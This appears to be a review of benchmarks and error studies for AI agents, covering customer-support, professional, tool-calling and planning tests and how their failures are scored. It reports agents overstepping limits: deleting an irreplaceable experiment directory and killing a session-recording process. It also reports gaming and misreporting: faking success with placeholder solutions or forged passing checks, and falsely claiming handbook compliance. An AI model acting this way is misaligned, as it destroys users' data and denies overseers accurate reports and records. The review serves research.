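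The third failure would have cost a customer money. CoreCraft accepts returns for 21 days after delivery, and the date in the task was 1 December. Gemini 3 Flash retrieved an order record that gave no delivery date. It seems to have read the digits 251105 in the shipment number as 5 November, and it drafted an email telling the customer that the return window had closed on 26 November. The parcel had arrived on 13 November, so the customer could still return it. GPT-5.2 noticed that the date was missing and looked it up.

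In the last example, an employee wanted product recommendations for a customer only if the customer didn't yet qualify for the Platinum loyalty tier. GPT-5.2 correctly worked out that she already qualified. It then made 11 more tool calls and wrote a promotional email anyway, with a heading about products priced above $0.

Gemini's guess is a failure of groundedness and the needless email is probably a failure of common sense. Both fit the hierarchy, but the searches don't. GPT-5.2 had the highest score in the first study, yet it gave up at level three in the motherboard task, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the Vortex Labs cards. Opus 4.6 adapted well in one search and badly in another, so it is hard to say whether it has "reached" adaptability. Surge AI chose these runs as illustrations, so they can't show how common each kind of failure was.

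### From 30% to 80%

By late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the CoreCraft list on Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page with 80.5%. In date order, the best published scores are 61%, about 43% and 80.5%, which looks like a slump and then a recovery.

The slump must come from differences in the tasks, the scoring or the harness. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort took both of the first two tests, and its score fell from 61% to around 30%, though the model hadn't become worse at customer support in two months. GPT-5 shows a similar gap. It passed 57% of tasks in the first study but only 30% of another 150 CoreCraft tasks, which Surge AI had held out of a training experiment and also graded on every criterion.

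The rise since then is harder to judge. In April, Surge AI's *Leaderboards* page showed GPT-5.2 at 42.6%, GPT-5.4 at 36.4% and Opus 4.6 at 30.8%. None of them is among the six models on the late-November CoreCraft list, or on the list in Surge AI's *Benchmarks* from earlier that month, so no model links the April scores to the November ones the way GPT-5.2 links the first two tests. The November lists also don't give a task count or a scoring rule for CoreCraft.

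All ten different CoreCraft scores on the April and November lists correspond, after rounding, to a whole number of passes out of 195. For example, 42.6% is 83 passes and 80.5% is 157. The test was therefore very probably the same size both times, perhaps 65 tasks with three attempts at each. Surge AI could still have replaced some tasks or relaxed the scoring, but a large, real improvement seems the most likely explanation. Rerunning GPT-5.2 on the current version would settle the question.

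If 195 is right, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over the two models tied for second place is six attempts. The benchmark is therefore not much use for ranking the best agents. A pass rate also doesn't show which of the five levels improved.

### Newer tests of professional judgement

Surge AI's more recent benchmarks give an agent less guidance about what the job involves. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, set 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks, which they estimate would take a professional an average of about 14 and 17 hours respectively. The agent gets a brief request and a folder of files, and has to find the problem itself. In one finance task, somebody asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out. The request doesn't mention that a colleague entered a share price in South African cents as rand, which makes a holding worth about $260,000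 appear to be worth $26 million.

An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and a typical task has around 50. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance, while the median model passed 0.6% and 2.5%. Finley and colleagues describe agents that accept a premise the files contradict, or carry a wrong figure through an otherwise consistent analysis. Such an agent could still show most of the five levels of capability, because it opens the right files and follows a sensible plan but never questions what it was told.

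Surge AI's public leaderboard gives the same model 48.3% in healthcare and 42.5% in finance, roughly twice as much, probably because it uses a more lenient scoring rule. The leaderboard's description of a related tax test mentions a threshold of 95% of the criteria, and Finley and colleagues found that this threshold multiplies the top five scores by an average of 2.7 in healthcare and 1.8 in finance. It can also let a serious mistake through. In the fund task, an agent could identify the wrong price, recommend releasing the reports before anyone corrects it, and still meet 95% of the criteria. Because the scoring rule alone can double a score, it is risky to compare CoreCraft scores without knowing which rule was used for each.

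In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages while doing routine office work. They changed the rules for each of the 65 tasks so that an agent couldn't rely on a handbook it had seen before, and graded the results with code instead of a model. The best agent passed 36.2% of attempts in July 2026. Some agents followed a plausible request from someone who had no authority to make it. Others ran a required check and then acted against the result, or falsely reported that they had complied. By late November, three models shared first place at 52.3% and the sixth was only about five points behind, so this benchmark doesn't separate the leaders well either.

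Other tests separate them much better. The table shows late-November scores for the six models on the CoreCraft list. The finance, healthcare, law and tax columns are DAYJOB tests. The last column is sudo L7, a set of 60 coding tasks that call for a senior engineer's judgement, for example to spot hidden risks or recognise that technically correct code shouldn't ship.

| Model | CoreCraft | Finance | Healthcare | Law | Tax | sudo L7 |
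|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% | 23.8% | 35.2% | 13.8% | 4.8% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 77.4% | 50.5% | 47.2% | 26.2% | 12.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.4% | 36.5% | 31.2% | 22.5% | 9.6% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.4% | 42.5% | 48.3% | 23.7% | 9.2% | 46.1% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 71.8% | 13.8% | 11.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.8% | 40.5% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 10.8% | 50.6% |

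Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are one point apart on CoreCraft, but in law Sonnet 5.5 passes about one attempt in four and Inkling 2 Small passes fewer than one in fifty. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on CoreCraft but does less than half as well as Gemini 4 Neon in finance. The tax test separates these models less clearly because it is so hard that no model scores above 15.6%.

If customer support does test the basic abilities behind every job, those abilities aren't enough for most of this work. Alternatively, some developers may have trained their models on tasks that resemble CoreCraft's, which would raise their CoreCraft scores more than their law or finance scores. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

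All six models score higher on CoreCraft than on any other test in the table. This fits a difficulty order, with customer support below professional judgement, and would also fit a prerequisite order. But the table includes only the top six models on CoreCraft, so it could not show a counterexample, which would be a model that did badly on CoreCraft and well elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the law test with 41.4% and comes second in finance with 45.8%. It isn't among the six, and Surge AI's list doesn't show whether it scored lower on CoreCraft or never took the test.

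## Studies that count and locate agents' mistakes

Ritchie and colleagues described which of their five levels agents' failures fell on, but didn't count the failures. Other researchers have counted thousands of mistakes. Their results support part of the pattern Surge AI reported, since weak models make more basic mistakes than strong ones. But the most visible mistakes often follow from an earlier mistake of a different kind, so a simple count can put a failure at the wrong level.

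*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count, based on 2,518 agent runs in three areas. In 1,851 of them, an agent completed tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, which the paper calls computer use. In another 565 it repaired real software projects, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The computer-use runs averaged 33 steps, the software runs 28 and the biology runs 10, and the longest run had 200. The computer-use and software runs came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so today's agents probably fail less often and perhaps differently.

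### What counts as a mistake

Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake if the agent commits to a decision that changes something, the decision is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it leads away from a solution. For example, misdiagnosing a bug and editing the wrong file counts as a mistake. Opening the wrong file to look around doesn't count, nor does running a sensible command that fails for a reason the agent couldn't have known.

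Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. A kappa of 0 means two people agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs into ten families. It also marked each one as a root mistake (a fresh error) or a cascade (a consequence of an earlier error). For example, an agent makes a root mistake if it wrongly assumes that a settings file is in a certain folder and writes a script that depends on it. If the next three commands fail because the file isn't there, those failures are cascades.

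The last column below multiplies each family's count by its root share.

| Family | Typical mistake | Share of all mistakes | Root share | Root mistakes, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Invalid command, repeated action | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning | Strategy that can't work | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning | False assumption, wrong diagnosis | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment | Assuming software is installed | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
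| Metacognition | Seeing trouble but not changing course | 4.3% | 19% | 60 |
| Five smaller families | Stopping early, losing information | 8.9% | 57% | 360 |

In the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake, 46% of those mistakes were in reasoning and planning, and only 24% were in action. This suggests a different priority for improvement than the total count of mistakes, which points mostly to how these agents carry out actions.

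Rahman and colleagues conclude that most action mistakes are symptoms of earlier ones. They are right about the proportion, but action still has more root mistakes than any other single family, so better execution would prevent many errors that no earlier mistake caused.

The cascades also complicate the idea of a ladder in which tool use is a prerequisite for planning. Within a run, the dependence often goes the other way, because an agent with a false belief about where a file is will issue bad commands however well it knows the tools. A string of bad tool calls is therefore poor evidence that an agent lacks basic tool skills. The agent may still need those skills before it can plan at all, so the cascades don't refute the prerequisite order.

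### A bad plan that looked like a payment problem

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a paper on tracing errors through long runs, describes an agent trying to upgrade a customer's flights. At step 25, the agent settled on a plan that the booking system didn't allow. The plan seems to have been to book one flight in business class and the other in economy, because at step 27 the agent requested business class but entered the return flight at its economy price. The system charged both flights as business, at $282 and $443, and the $725 total was more than the customer's gift card held.

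At step 31 the agent tried the same change with another gift card, and that failed too. It then decided the payment was at fault and retried payments from step 33 to step 43. At step 45 it gave up and transferred the customer to a person.

The run failed because of the plan at step 25, which no payment method could have made work. An evaluator who counted rejected calls would find a cluster of payment errors and might classify the run as a tool-use failure, while one who noticed the repetition might classify it as a failure of adaptability, Surge AI's third level. Training the agent to handle gift cards would not have fixed the planning error.

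Even researchers who look for the cause of a failure can choose different steps. The agent made an earlier false claim at step 15 and later corrected it. *AgentRx* (2026) would skip that error because it defines the critical failure as the earliest one from which the agent doesn't recover. Rahman and colleagues would choose the earliest step that met their three conditions, even if the agent later recovered from it.

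The studies also count mistakes differently. Rahman and colleagues count every wrong step, including those caused by an earlier mistake, so a series of failed payments could add several action mistakes to their total. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a study of agents that query medical records, doesn't count errors that follow from an earlier one. Two research teams could therefore agree about what happened in the same runs and still report different shares of planning and tool-use errors.

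### Recovering from a mistake and noticing it

After a first mistake, agents in Rahman and colleagues' sample solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6% they kept acting without correcting it. The researchers call the combination of not recovering, not noticing and carrying on a "failure signature". All three occurred in only 13.7% of runs. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in about 19%, so they don't tend to occur together.

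This is probably because the two main kinds of task produce opposite patterns. In software engineering, agents failed to notice 76% of first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages prompted them to correct course. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.

Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery within either group. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed the mistake, and computer-use agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing directional because the samples are smaller.

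If these findings hold up, they make it harder to treat adaptability as a single level. Surge AI's definition combines noticing that an approach has failed with changing it, and an agent can apparently do the first without the second. Recovery also depends heavily on feedback from the environment, so the same agent could look adaptable on a software project with good tests but not at a bare terminal.

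Mistakes also come in runs. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Some of this pattern may come from mixing easy and hard runs rather than from one error causing others. Suppose 90% of steps belong to easy runs, in which an agent errs 2% of the time, and 10% belong to hard runs, in which it errs half the time. Even if no error ever caused another, an error across all steps would be about eight times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, because a wrong step suggests that the run is hard.

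Cascades are a more direct sign that errors spread. Root mistakes make up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run but only 39% in the last third, so late mistakes are more often caused by earlier ones. That comparison relies on a language model's judgment of which mistakes caused others, whereas the step-to-step figures use only the labels for correct and incorrect steps.

Many failures built up through several weak decisions. The annotators found no single decisive mistake in 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed. The statistics about first mistakes leave these runs out, and a diagnosis that assigns each failed run to one level would have to put them in a category that may not fit.

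### Whether weak models fail low and strong models fail high

Several studies support the first half of this pattern. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on tasks that need several tool calls, and had a language model sort every failed run from four of the models. Wrong parameters and unauthorised tool calls occurred mainly in lightweight models. These models tended to paste a user's words into a field that needed an identifier, as Nova 1 Pro did in CoreCraft.

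But the most common failure in all four models was calling tools in the wrong order, for example changing a record before looking up the information needed to change it. Most rankings would class this as a planning or tool-use failure, so the stronger models didn't mainly fail at anything like common sense. The scoring rule may exaggerate how common these failures are, because a run that broke the required order failed even if it left the database in the right state.

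*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among six models. Leaving out a required tool call accounted for 52–57% of the stronger models' failures, while weaker models more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a call. Most of the authors work for Vectara, which makes one of the three agent frameworks tested. A bigger problem for ranking abilities is that all five failure types describe tool calls, so a strong model that skipped a call because it misunderstood the request would still be counted as having a tool-call failure.

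A harness can also shift strong models' failures to the most basic level of a hierarchy. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) compares the same models under one light harness and two more demanding ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the required output format once under the light harness, but ten and eight times under the demanding ones. Format violations made up 25 of the 26 failures that Gemini and another capable model, Qwen3.5-122B, had under the demanding harnesses. Those harnesses created more chances to fail at something basic, but did not make either model less able.

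*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares a GPT model with a Claude model but identifies them inconsistently. The main text lists GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, while a figure caption with the same success rates lists GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Both pairs are well behind current models.

A language model sorted 1,995 failed runs from web, operating-system, database and robot-arm tasks into seven categories. Planning errors were the largest category for both the GPT model (64.9% of its failures) and the Claude model (46.5%). Memory limits caused 18.3% of the GPT model's failures but only 2.2% of the Claude model's. The Claude model more often missed or mishandled changes in its environment (32.5%) or misread instructions (16.5%).

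The Claude model was somewhat stronger, solving 39.9% of tasks to the GPT model's 33.4%. On Surge AI's levels, the GPT model's typical failures are roughly at levels two and four, and the Claude model's extra failures are at levels three and five, so it is hard to say that one model fails at low levels and the other at high ones. How their failures differ also depends on the task. On web tasks, planning errors caused more than 72% of both models' failures. On operating-system tasks, planning errors were still the GPT model's largest category, at 57.7%, but the Claude model's largest was environment failures, at 44.3%.

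The best evidence for an orderly progression comes from a narrower test, *ContractBench*. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used it to examine whether 38 models could pass along items such as temporary links and access tokens unaltered and before they expired. They report that failures shift from not getting through the first steps of a procedure to losing track of its constraints over a long run. However, successive GPT-5 versions scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%, so a newer model could lose an ability that its predecessor had.

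*WorldBench* (2026) reports broadly similar results. The smallest models it tested often ran out of allowed steps, which accounted for up to 43% of one model's failures, while stronger models more often finished with the wrong output. These labels describe how a run ended, but a wrong output can come from a bad tool call, a bad plan or a misunderstanding.

*CritICL* (2026) provides some evidence against a shift in failure types. It compares the failures of weaker and stronger models in the same family. The ranking of failure types by frequency was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.91 for Qwen models and 0.88 for Llama models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If the same holds for agents, making a model larger would reduce its failures without shifting them to higher levels of a hierarchy.

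Early failures can also hide a weak model's other weaknesses, as in Surge AI's results. Yang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by writing each task in a cooperative version and six difficult ones, including one in which the user leaves out essential information. The five proprietary models passed an average of 42.9% of tasks in the cooperative version and 23.5% when information was missing. The lightweight models' pass rate fell from 16.4% to 7.3%.

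The lightweight models lost proportionally more, 56% compared with 45%. They apparently have at least as much trouble working out what a user hasn't said, even though most of their failed runs look like problems with tools. So weak models' failures show up at the low levels partly because the models fail at those levels first. Strong models fail at many levels, including the lowest, and no study here shows that their remaining failures are mainly at the highest levels.

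### How far to trust the labels

All these comparisons depend on a person, or more often a language model, putting each failure in the right category. Rahman and colleagues checked this by giving the mistakes to a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Agreement between the two judges, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for the ten broad families, 0.64 for separating root mistakes from cascading ones, and only 0.30 for the fine categories.

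Given how common each family is, a kappa of 0.66 means that the judges chose the same family for about three-quarters of the mistakes. They disagreed about whether the mistake was a root or a cascade in nearly one in five cases. They probably agreed on the fine category only about a third of the time. The researchers therefore base their conclusions on the broad labels, which seems right. Their statement that a flawed strategy is the most common mistake deserves little weight, because flawed strategy is a fine category.

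Both judges are Google models, so they may share blind spots, and a judge from another company might agree with them less. The human labels may not be fully independent either, because in at least the science runs, annotators saw suggestions from a language model while they worked. They were told to check each step themselves, but two people who see the same suggestion may agree partly because of it.

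Hindsight is another concern. Rahman and colleagues say that a step counts as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. Yet some of their step labels draw on *CodeTracer* (2026), whose annotators started from the failed test and worked backwards to the decision that led to it. That method is good for finding causes, but annotators using it can easily blame a decision that looked reasonable when the agent made it.

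In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested judges on failures with known causes. They took successful runs, inserted one of ten kinds of fault, and checked by hand that the result made sense. Given the full run and a list of the ten kinds, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 identified the right one in only 18–21% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing. A method that checked for each kind of fault separately before choosing the most damaging one reached 42–46%.

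Newer judges also struggle to find where a run went wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' tests of six models, the best model found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. The labels must contain useful information, because a small model trained on them did better than these judges. When the researchers used the small model to choose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. These results support the labels for which steps were wrong, but not the labels for the kind of mistake, which the small model never used.

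### Solved runs that did damage

Most studies of failure look only at runs that failed. Rahman and colleagues also searched successful runs for unsafe actions. In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the agent built the project and the benchmark scored the task as solved. Another agent killed the process recording its session and also passed.

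Across all the runs, the main judge found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The judges' estimates of how many solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14, or about 0.3% to 1.2% of the roughly 1,150 solved runs. Even at the lower rate, an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day would regularly do such damage.

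Other agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic test to catch it. Scoring these agents by pass rate would give them credit for abilities they hadn't used.

Labelling each step doesn't reliably catch the damage either. The annotators marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, because deleting a directory can advance a task. *AgentAtlas* (2026) proposes giving each failure one label for the kind of mistake and another for its impact. An evaluator could then record the deleted experiment as an unsafe side effect even though the agent did what the task asked.

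## Benchmarks for single abilities and benchmarks for whole tasks

Sorting failed runs into levels is slow, and judges often disagree about the labels. Evaluators can instead write a separate test for each ability and compare the scores. They can then tell, without reading an agent's trajectories, whether it is weaker at planning or at tool calls.

Few tests measure one ability alone, and most real jobs need several at once. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how research has moved from studying whether a model can make one correct tool call to studying whether it can coordinate many tools over a long run, and treats these as different levels of capability.

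### Correct tool calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the usual test of tool calls. In an item from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a simplified version of the test, a user has a die with a 60% chance of landing on six and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has a function that calculates such probabilities, and it passes if it calls the function with the values 20, 5 and 0.6, without having to work out the answer itself.

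Other items offer several functions or need several calls. Some offer only functions that don't fit, so the right response is to call none. As *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains, the scoring code compares the structure of each call with a reference, so details like spacing don't matter. These items come close to testing only Surge AI's lowest level, though knowing when not to call a function also takes some judgement.

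Later versions of BFCL are much more demanding. The third added multi-turn conversations, and the fourth has 800 multi-turn tasks: 200 basic ones, 200 with a lot of text to keep track of, 200 with a missing function and 200 with a missing parameter (*Beyond Outcomes*, 2026). The basic tasks involve file systems, vehicle controls, share trading and travel booking. The evaluator runs the agent's calls and checks the resulting state, so an agent can pass even if it takes an unusual route (*Write, Execute, Refine*, 2026).

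The fourth version also tests web search and memory. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, found that the best models already excelled at single-turn calls but that memory and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems. The scoring now gives these harder abilities more weight than single-turn calls. According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), calls written by the benchmark's authors, calls contributed by users and items with no suitable function each make up 10% of the overall score. Conversations make up 30%, and search and memory tasks make up 40%. A model with perfect single calls and no other ability would score 30 out of 100.

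The highest BFCL score in *Atria Dawn* (2026), a September comparison by the developers of the model Atria Dawn, is their own model's 77.0. The comparison includes GPT, Claude and Qwen models but gives no BFCL scores for them. An overall score of 77 could come from 95% on the single-call parts and about 69% on the rest, or from 80% on the single-call parts and about 76% on the rest.

BFCL began as a test of one level, but its overall score now averages several, so it can also hide changes within one model. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes a model trained for business software whose overall BFCL score barely changed, although it improved at web search and became slightly worse at memory, at the authors' own single calls and at recognising when no function fits.

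### Six parts of tool use

*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) scores six parts of tool use separately: planning a series of calls, reasoning about the next step, retrieving the right tool, understanding its parameters, following instructions about how to write the call, and reviewing what the tool returns. A sample item from the benchmark's code repository, OpenCompass' *T-Eval* (2023), gives the model a description of an Airbnb search function and an instruction to call it for Berlin. This item tests only whether the model can write the call in the required format, because the instruction already names the function and the place.

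One of T-Eval's measures for multi-step tasks is how closely the model's next call matches the expected one at each step (*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, 2025). T-Eval has 23,305 cases and averages 5.8 calls per query, according to *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025).

Separate scores can show that a model is strong in one ability and weak in another. *ToLeaP* (2025) reports results for small open models and tests some parts in both plain text and JSON, a structured data format. Mistral's Ministral 8B scored 97% or more at following instructions and 67–79% at planning, but at most 16% at retrieving tools and 13% at understanding them. Surge AI's hierarchy puts planning above choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, so the model seems to have the higher ability without the lower one.

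The format of the answers may explain it, though. Qwen2.5 7B scored 67% at following instructions in plain text and 99% in JSON, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 82% at planning in plain text and 60% in JSON. A single formatting problem could easily have caused Ministral's very low scores for reasoning, retrieving and understanding. Somebody would need to read Ministral's answers before treating it as a counterexample to a prerequisite order.

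T-Eval avoids one problem with whole-task benchmarks by scoring a written plan separately, so a model can score well on planning without making any tool calls. Chen and colleagues report that its results agree with tests that score only outcomes. Researchers still use T-Eval, for example in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), but the models above date from 2024, so their scores don't show how today's best systems would do.

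### Planning a trip to Nanjing

*DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning with shopping and travel tasks. In a sample plan, three people take a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing, including a birthday dinner, for 2,923 yuan. The agent has to look up trains, hotels, restaurants, sights and the travel times between them, then write a budget and a timetable to the minute.

A language model converts the plan into a fixed format, and code then scores it. The code runs 21 feasibility checks, grouped into eight dimensions such as opening hours and correct costs. It also checks the user's requirements, such as a hotel with a washing machine. The "composite" score averages the scores for feasibility and personal requirements, while "case accuracy" counts only plans with no mistakes.

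In the sample plan, the travellers reach the Nanjing Museum at 8:37 and wait until it opens at 9:00. If the agent had scheduled the visit for 8:37 and done everything else correctly, it would have failed one of the eight dimensions. Its composite score would have been about 94%, but its case accuracy would have been zero.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort had the best results. Its composite score in travel was 85.8%, but only 35.0% of its travel plans were fully correct. Its case accuracy averaged 44.6% across travel and shopping. Models have improved a lot since then, so the best current systems probably do much better.

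These tasks require more than planning. When Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, the most common problems were in fitting the parts of a plan together, but the agent also skipped look-ups and misstated facts. Their example of recording a price of 100 yuan as 150 is a failure of groundedness. Skipping a look-up of travel times could also lead to an impossible timetable, even if the plan was sensible.

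Models also compare differently on the two kinds of planning. In shopping, Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 51.7% of carts fully correct, close to GPT-5.2's 54.2%. In travel, it scored 5.9% to GPT-5.2's 35.0%. An evaluator who ran only the shopping test would conclude that the two models plan about equally well.

Gaia2 uses whole tasks but reports separate scores for abilities such as adaptability and handling ambiguity. To test adaptability, an evaluator could have a restaurant cancel a booking after the agent has made it. To test ambiguity, the evaluator could tell the agent to message Sam when the user knows two people called Sam. These scores are closer to Surge AI's higher levels than BFCL's single-call tests are. But both of these tasks also require tool calls, so a low adaptability score could reflect weak tool use.

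### Customer service with a customer who can act

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an agent talks to a simulated customer and has to follow a company's policy. The benchmark covers an airline, a shop and a phone company. In one phone-company task, the customer can't use mobile data. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. So the agent has to work out what is wrong and guide the customer through the steps.

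In the phone company tasks, code checks only the final state, such as whether the data connection works. In the airline and shop tasks, the agent must tell the customer all the essential information and leave the database correct (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026). These tasks draw on all five levels of Surge AI's hierarchy and on a skill the hierarchy doesn't list, getting another person to do something.

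Barres and colleagues measured how much that skill matters by rerunning the phone-company tasks without a customer. The agent got a written summary of the problem and control of every tool. Success rates were higher than with a customer, by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. Some of this gain may have come from the summary, which also stated what would count as success. When the researchers kept the customer but gave agents the full list of correct steps, both models improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1.

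Some of the phone-company tasks also depend on others. An agent often has to restore a customer's phone service before it can fix the mobile data, so Barres and colleagues designed the data problems to be harder. Models failed more often on the harder problems. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than o4-mini on data problems and worse on service problems, so a single score can't always rank models, even when one task depends on another.

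All of these models are from 2025. The *Atria Dawn* comparison uses a successor, τ³-bench. The top scores on its banking tasks were 55.2 for Qwen 3.8 Max, 48.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 46.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Long jobs across many applications

Toolathlon tests long tasks that involve many applications. AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, also has agents work across several business applications. One such task might require an agent to find overdue invoices in an accounting program, look up each customer's contact in a sales database, and send reminders by email. The agent would need tool use and planning throughout, groundedness to get the names and amounts right, and common sense to leave out a customer who had just agreed to a later payment date.

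*Occamy-1.0* describes AutomationBench as 600 public tasks scored by code that checks the final state of a simulated set of applications against conditions the agent can't see. The code gives no credit for conditions that were already true at the start, so an agent can't score by doing nothing. The highest score in the *Atria Dawn* comparison was 53.8.

The table matches each benchmark to the levels of Surge AI's hierarchy. The matches are judgements about which abilities a typical item requires, because most of these benchmarks weren't designed around the hierarchy.

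| Benchmark | What a typical item requires | Levels it demands |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single calls | Calling a function with values from a question | Tool use |
| BFCL, conversations | Managing files or bookings over several turns | Tool use, planning, groundedness; common sense if something is missing |
| T-Eval | One part of a series of calls | Tool use and planning, scored separately |
| DeepPlanning | A feasible trip or the right shopping cart | Mainly planning, with tool use, groundedness and common sense |
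| Gaia2 | A task aimed at one ability, such as adaptability | That ability, plus tool use |
| τ²-bench | Solving a customer's problem within company policy | All five, plus guiding a person |
| Toolathlon and AutomationBench | A long job across several applications | Potentially all five |

Only BFCL's single calls isolate one level reasonably well, and that level is the lowest, tool use. Benchmarks that require adaptability or common sense nearly always require tool use too. If agents never pass the higher tests without passing the lower ones, that may be partly because evaluators seldom test the higher abilities without tools.

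### Credit for getting part of the way

AgentBoard scores agents partly by their progress through subgoals. Suppose an evaluator divides the refund for a broken keyboard into four subgoals: finding the order, checking the policy, issuing the refund and telling the customer. An agent that finds the order, checks the policy and then stops has made 50% progress. A pass rate would give it zero, the same as an agent that never found the order.

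*Occamy-1.0* reports both a strict pass rate and a partial-credit score for AutomationBench because the pass rate alone doesn't show most of the change from one version of a model in training to the next. With partial credit, a developer can see that an agent is getting further through its tasks before it completes any of them.

The score doesn't show which ability an agent lacks, though. The agent that stopped after checking the policy gets 50% whether it was unable to use the refund tool or misread the policy and decided that no refund was due.

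Progress scores can also reward the wrong behavior. If all four subgoals count equally, an agent that does everything except issue the refund scores 75%, even if it told the customer that the money was on its way. An agent that completed two subgoals and then called a colleague would score only 50%, though most shops would prefer it.

### Succeeding once or every time

Agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators deal with this in two common ways. *Pass@k* counts a task as passed if at least one of *k* runs succeeds, while *pass^k* counts it only if all *k* runs succeed. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

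$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass@3 of 99.2%, because the chance of failing three times in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Its pass^3 is only 51.2%, because all three attempts must succeed, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8.

Pass@k makes sense when there is a way to pick out the successful attempt, such as running tests on a piece of code. Pass^k is better for customer service, where a shop wants the same request to get the right response every time. The choice also matters for capability levels, because pass@k is closer to measuring whether an agent can do a task at all, while pass^k is closer to measuring whether anyone should rely on it to do so.

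Independence is a strong assumption when some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always passes 80 of 100 tasks and never passes the other 20 has an average success rate of 80%, and its pass@3 and pass^3 are also 80%. Evaluators therefore have to repeat each task, because they can't calculate pass@3 and pass^3 from the average.

Barres and colleagues ran every task four times. If an agent passes a task in three of the four runs, only one of the four possible sets of three runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 25%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because every set of three runs includes a success.

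Repeated runs can show differences in consistency that a single run misses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about half of both the airline and the phone-company tasks on a single run, but its pass^k fell faster for the phone company as *k* increased. Its phone-company failures must therefore have been less concentrated in particular tasks, and harder to predict, than its airline failures.

### Why a whole-task score isn't a level

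A score of 50% on τ²-bench doesn't show whether an agent is bad at diagnosing faults, following policy or explaining things to customers. An early failure also hides any weaknesses that would have shown up later in the task, as it does in CoreCraft.

An agent can fail a task because the simulated customer, also a language model, makes a mistake. Barres and colleagues had people check conversations for these mistakes and found ones serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of phone-company conversations. If those rates held for every run, even a perfect agent would score only about 87% on the airline tasks.

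The choice of simulator therefore affects the score. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to play the customer, while *Synthesize and Reward* used a Qwen model, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, even for the same tasks.

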